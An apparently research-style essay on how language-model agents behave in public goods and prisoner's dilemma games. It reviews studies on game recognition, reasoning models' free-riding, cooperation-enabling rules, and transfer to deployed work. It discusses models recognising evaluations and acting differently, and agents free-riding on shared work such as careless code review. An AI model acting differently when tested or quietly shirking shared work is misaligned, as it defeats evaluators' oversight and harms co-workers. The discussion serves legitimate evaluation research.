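A model may recognise a public goods game or a prisoner's dilemma and repeat the textbook answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* makes this easy by using the game's academic name in its prompts. Affonso's prompts label the options only with letters, but the models' written reasons still contain words such as "defect" and "equilibrium".

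A model that recognises a game may still be reasoning about the payoffs. To test this, a researcher could raise r to 6 in a four-player game while keeping the usual description. Each contributed token would then return 1.5 tokens to its contributor, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. A model that can calculate this return but still contributes nothing is probably repeating the textbook answer. If it gets the calculation wrong, it has more likely misunderstood the game.

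*Corrupted by Reasoning* also tested a prompt that described the game as a community project and removed its academic name. With this prompt, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 46% of its decisions, down from 69%, while Llama's average contribution barely changed. o1-mini may have made fewer low contributions because it was less likely to recognize the game. But as in other experiments on wording, the new prompt also added content, asking agents to consider "the community's overall success" when they chose a group. Each model also played only one game with it.

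A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it doesn't know the game. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance. Recognising a test could raise contributions if the model has learned that tests reward good behaviour, or lower them if it thinks the test is about game theory and that free-riding is the right answer.

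None of the public goods experiments discussed here measures this effect. Searching the written reasoning for words such as "test" or "experiment" would be a start, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. A better check would put the choice inside a realistic work task and include, in half of the prompts, a line saying that the task is an evaluation. The prompts would otherwise be identical, so a difference in contributions would have to come from that line.

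### Whether reasoning models free-ride

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language-model agents in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5. When each game lasted a single round, the newer models almost always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning and a small Qwen model without reasoning training. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

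These results are weak evidence of the models' default behaviour, because every prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's own points, which in a single round means defecting. GPT-4o contributed 69% of its tokens in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where it had no such instruction, could receive rewards and played for 15 rounds.

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation pay, while keeping the selfish instruction:

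- Under repetition, the same players kept playing together, with random stopping at δ = 0.8.
- Under reputation, players changed partners each round but could see a new partner's recent choices. In one version they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- A mediator could act for any player who delegated the decision to it. For example, it could cooperate if everyone delegated and defect otherwise.
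- Contracts let the players agree on payments that depended on their choices.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the public goods game, each player had one point and gained half a point by withholding it. A contract that took more than half a point from each free-rider and gave it to the other players would therefore make contributing the best choice for a selfish player.

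The table shows average earnings across the four dilemmas, where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Rule | Earnings with an equal mix of models | Earnings after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
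| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The same models, with the same selfish goal, went from almost always defecting to often cooperating when the rules changed. Their most common reason for cooperating was their own payoff. This is good news for designers of agent systems, but it also means that selfish agents can produce a high contribution rate. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation was highest in the prisoner's dilemma, and they suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data.

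The most direct evidence on reasoning comes from three pairs of related models in Affonso's benchmark. All six belonged to the cheaper group, so they faced the same kinds of partners.

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% | +5.6 |

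If reasoning generally led to free-riding, all three differences should be clearly negative. GPT-5 is a counterexample, since it cooperated for nine of ten rounds with high reasoning effort in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Their results could fit the claim because OpenAI's GPT-5 models reason by default, although Affonso lists these two as models without thinking.

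In a related game, by contrast, models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated an earlier experiment in which agents share a resource that they can exhaust, and added reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Taking less from a shared resource may be easier to justify by calculation than contributing to a pot, because everyone loses future income if the resource runs out.

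The claim that reasoning models free-ride therefore fits o1-mini in one experiment, and perhaps o1-preview, but the later results don't support it as a general rule. Reasoning can help a model find the selfish choice in a single round, but it can also help the model work out that cooperation is worthwhile when the game continues or the players can sign a contract.

### From tokens to deployed work

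None of these studies tests whether a model's contributions in a token game predict how it behaves in deployed work. Affonso argues that capability benchmarks do not measure whether an agent cooperates, and he offers his games as a complement. But he lists natural-language negotiation and real economic stakes among the conditions he did not test.

Evidence is mixed on whether people's choices in cooperation games predict their behaviour elsewhere. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) found that Ethiopian groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) found that social preference games poorly explained people's social behaviour outside the laboratory. Language models' choices may transfer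 even less reliably, since small changes to a prompt can alter them within the same game.

The strongest argument for the game is that it gives the researcher control. In a real project, an agent may do little shared work because it lacks the skill, has misunderstood its role or expects another agent to do it. In a token game, every agent can contribute, and the researcher knows exactly how much an agent gives up by contributing. The researcher can also replay a decision and change only the announced ending, which is rarely possible in real work. Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 54% cooperation to zero between rounds nine and ten would be hard to detect in a project where each step was a different task.

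But the game achieves this control by leaving out much of what might matter in use. Deployed agents usually have a goal from an employer or customer, and in *CoopEval* models followed a selfish goal closely. Deployed agents can also often talk to one another, and someone may read their logs. Contributions to shared work have no obvious scale like the game's 0 to 20. An agent can free-ride by checking a colleague's code carelessly, and the others may not notice for weeks.

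Many deployed tasks also have a visible end, such as a deadline or the closing of a support request, and behaviour in the last round may matter more than the average in these tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps, and half its value depends on a careful handover in the last one. If agents cooperated at the rates in Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 would score 65% and Gemini 3 Pro 31% with steps weighted by value. Their ordinary averages are much closer, at 71.5% and 56.2%.

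A deployed agent may also respond differently to an ending. It might start another project with the same colleagues the next day, or its employer might check the handover, and either would give it a reason to cooperate until the end. Neither reason exists in a token game that ends completely after round ten.

Researchers could directly test whether behavior in the game carries over to other work by giving several models both a token game and a shared software project. In the project, each agent would divide a fixed amount of computing time between its own task and tests the whole team needs. Half of the teams would know the deadline. If the models that cut their contributions most in a known last round also stopped working on the shared tests as the deadline approached, the game would have predicted something useful about how models behave in deployed work.
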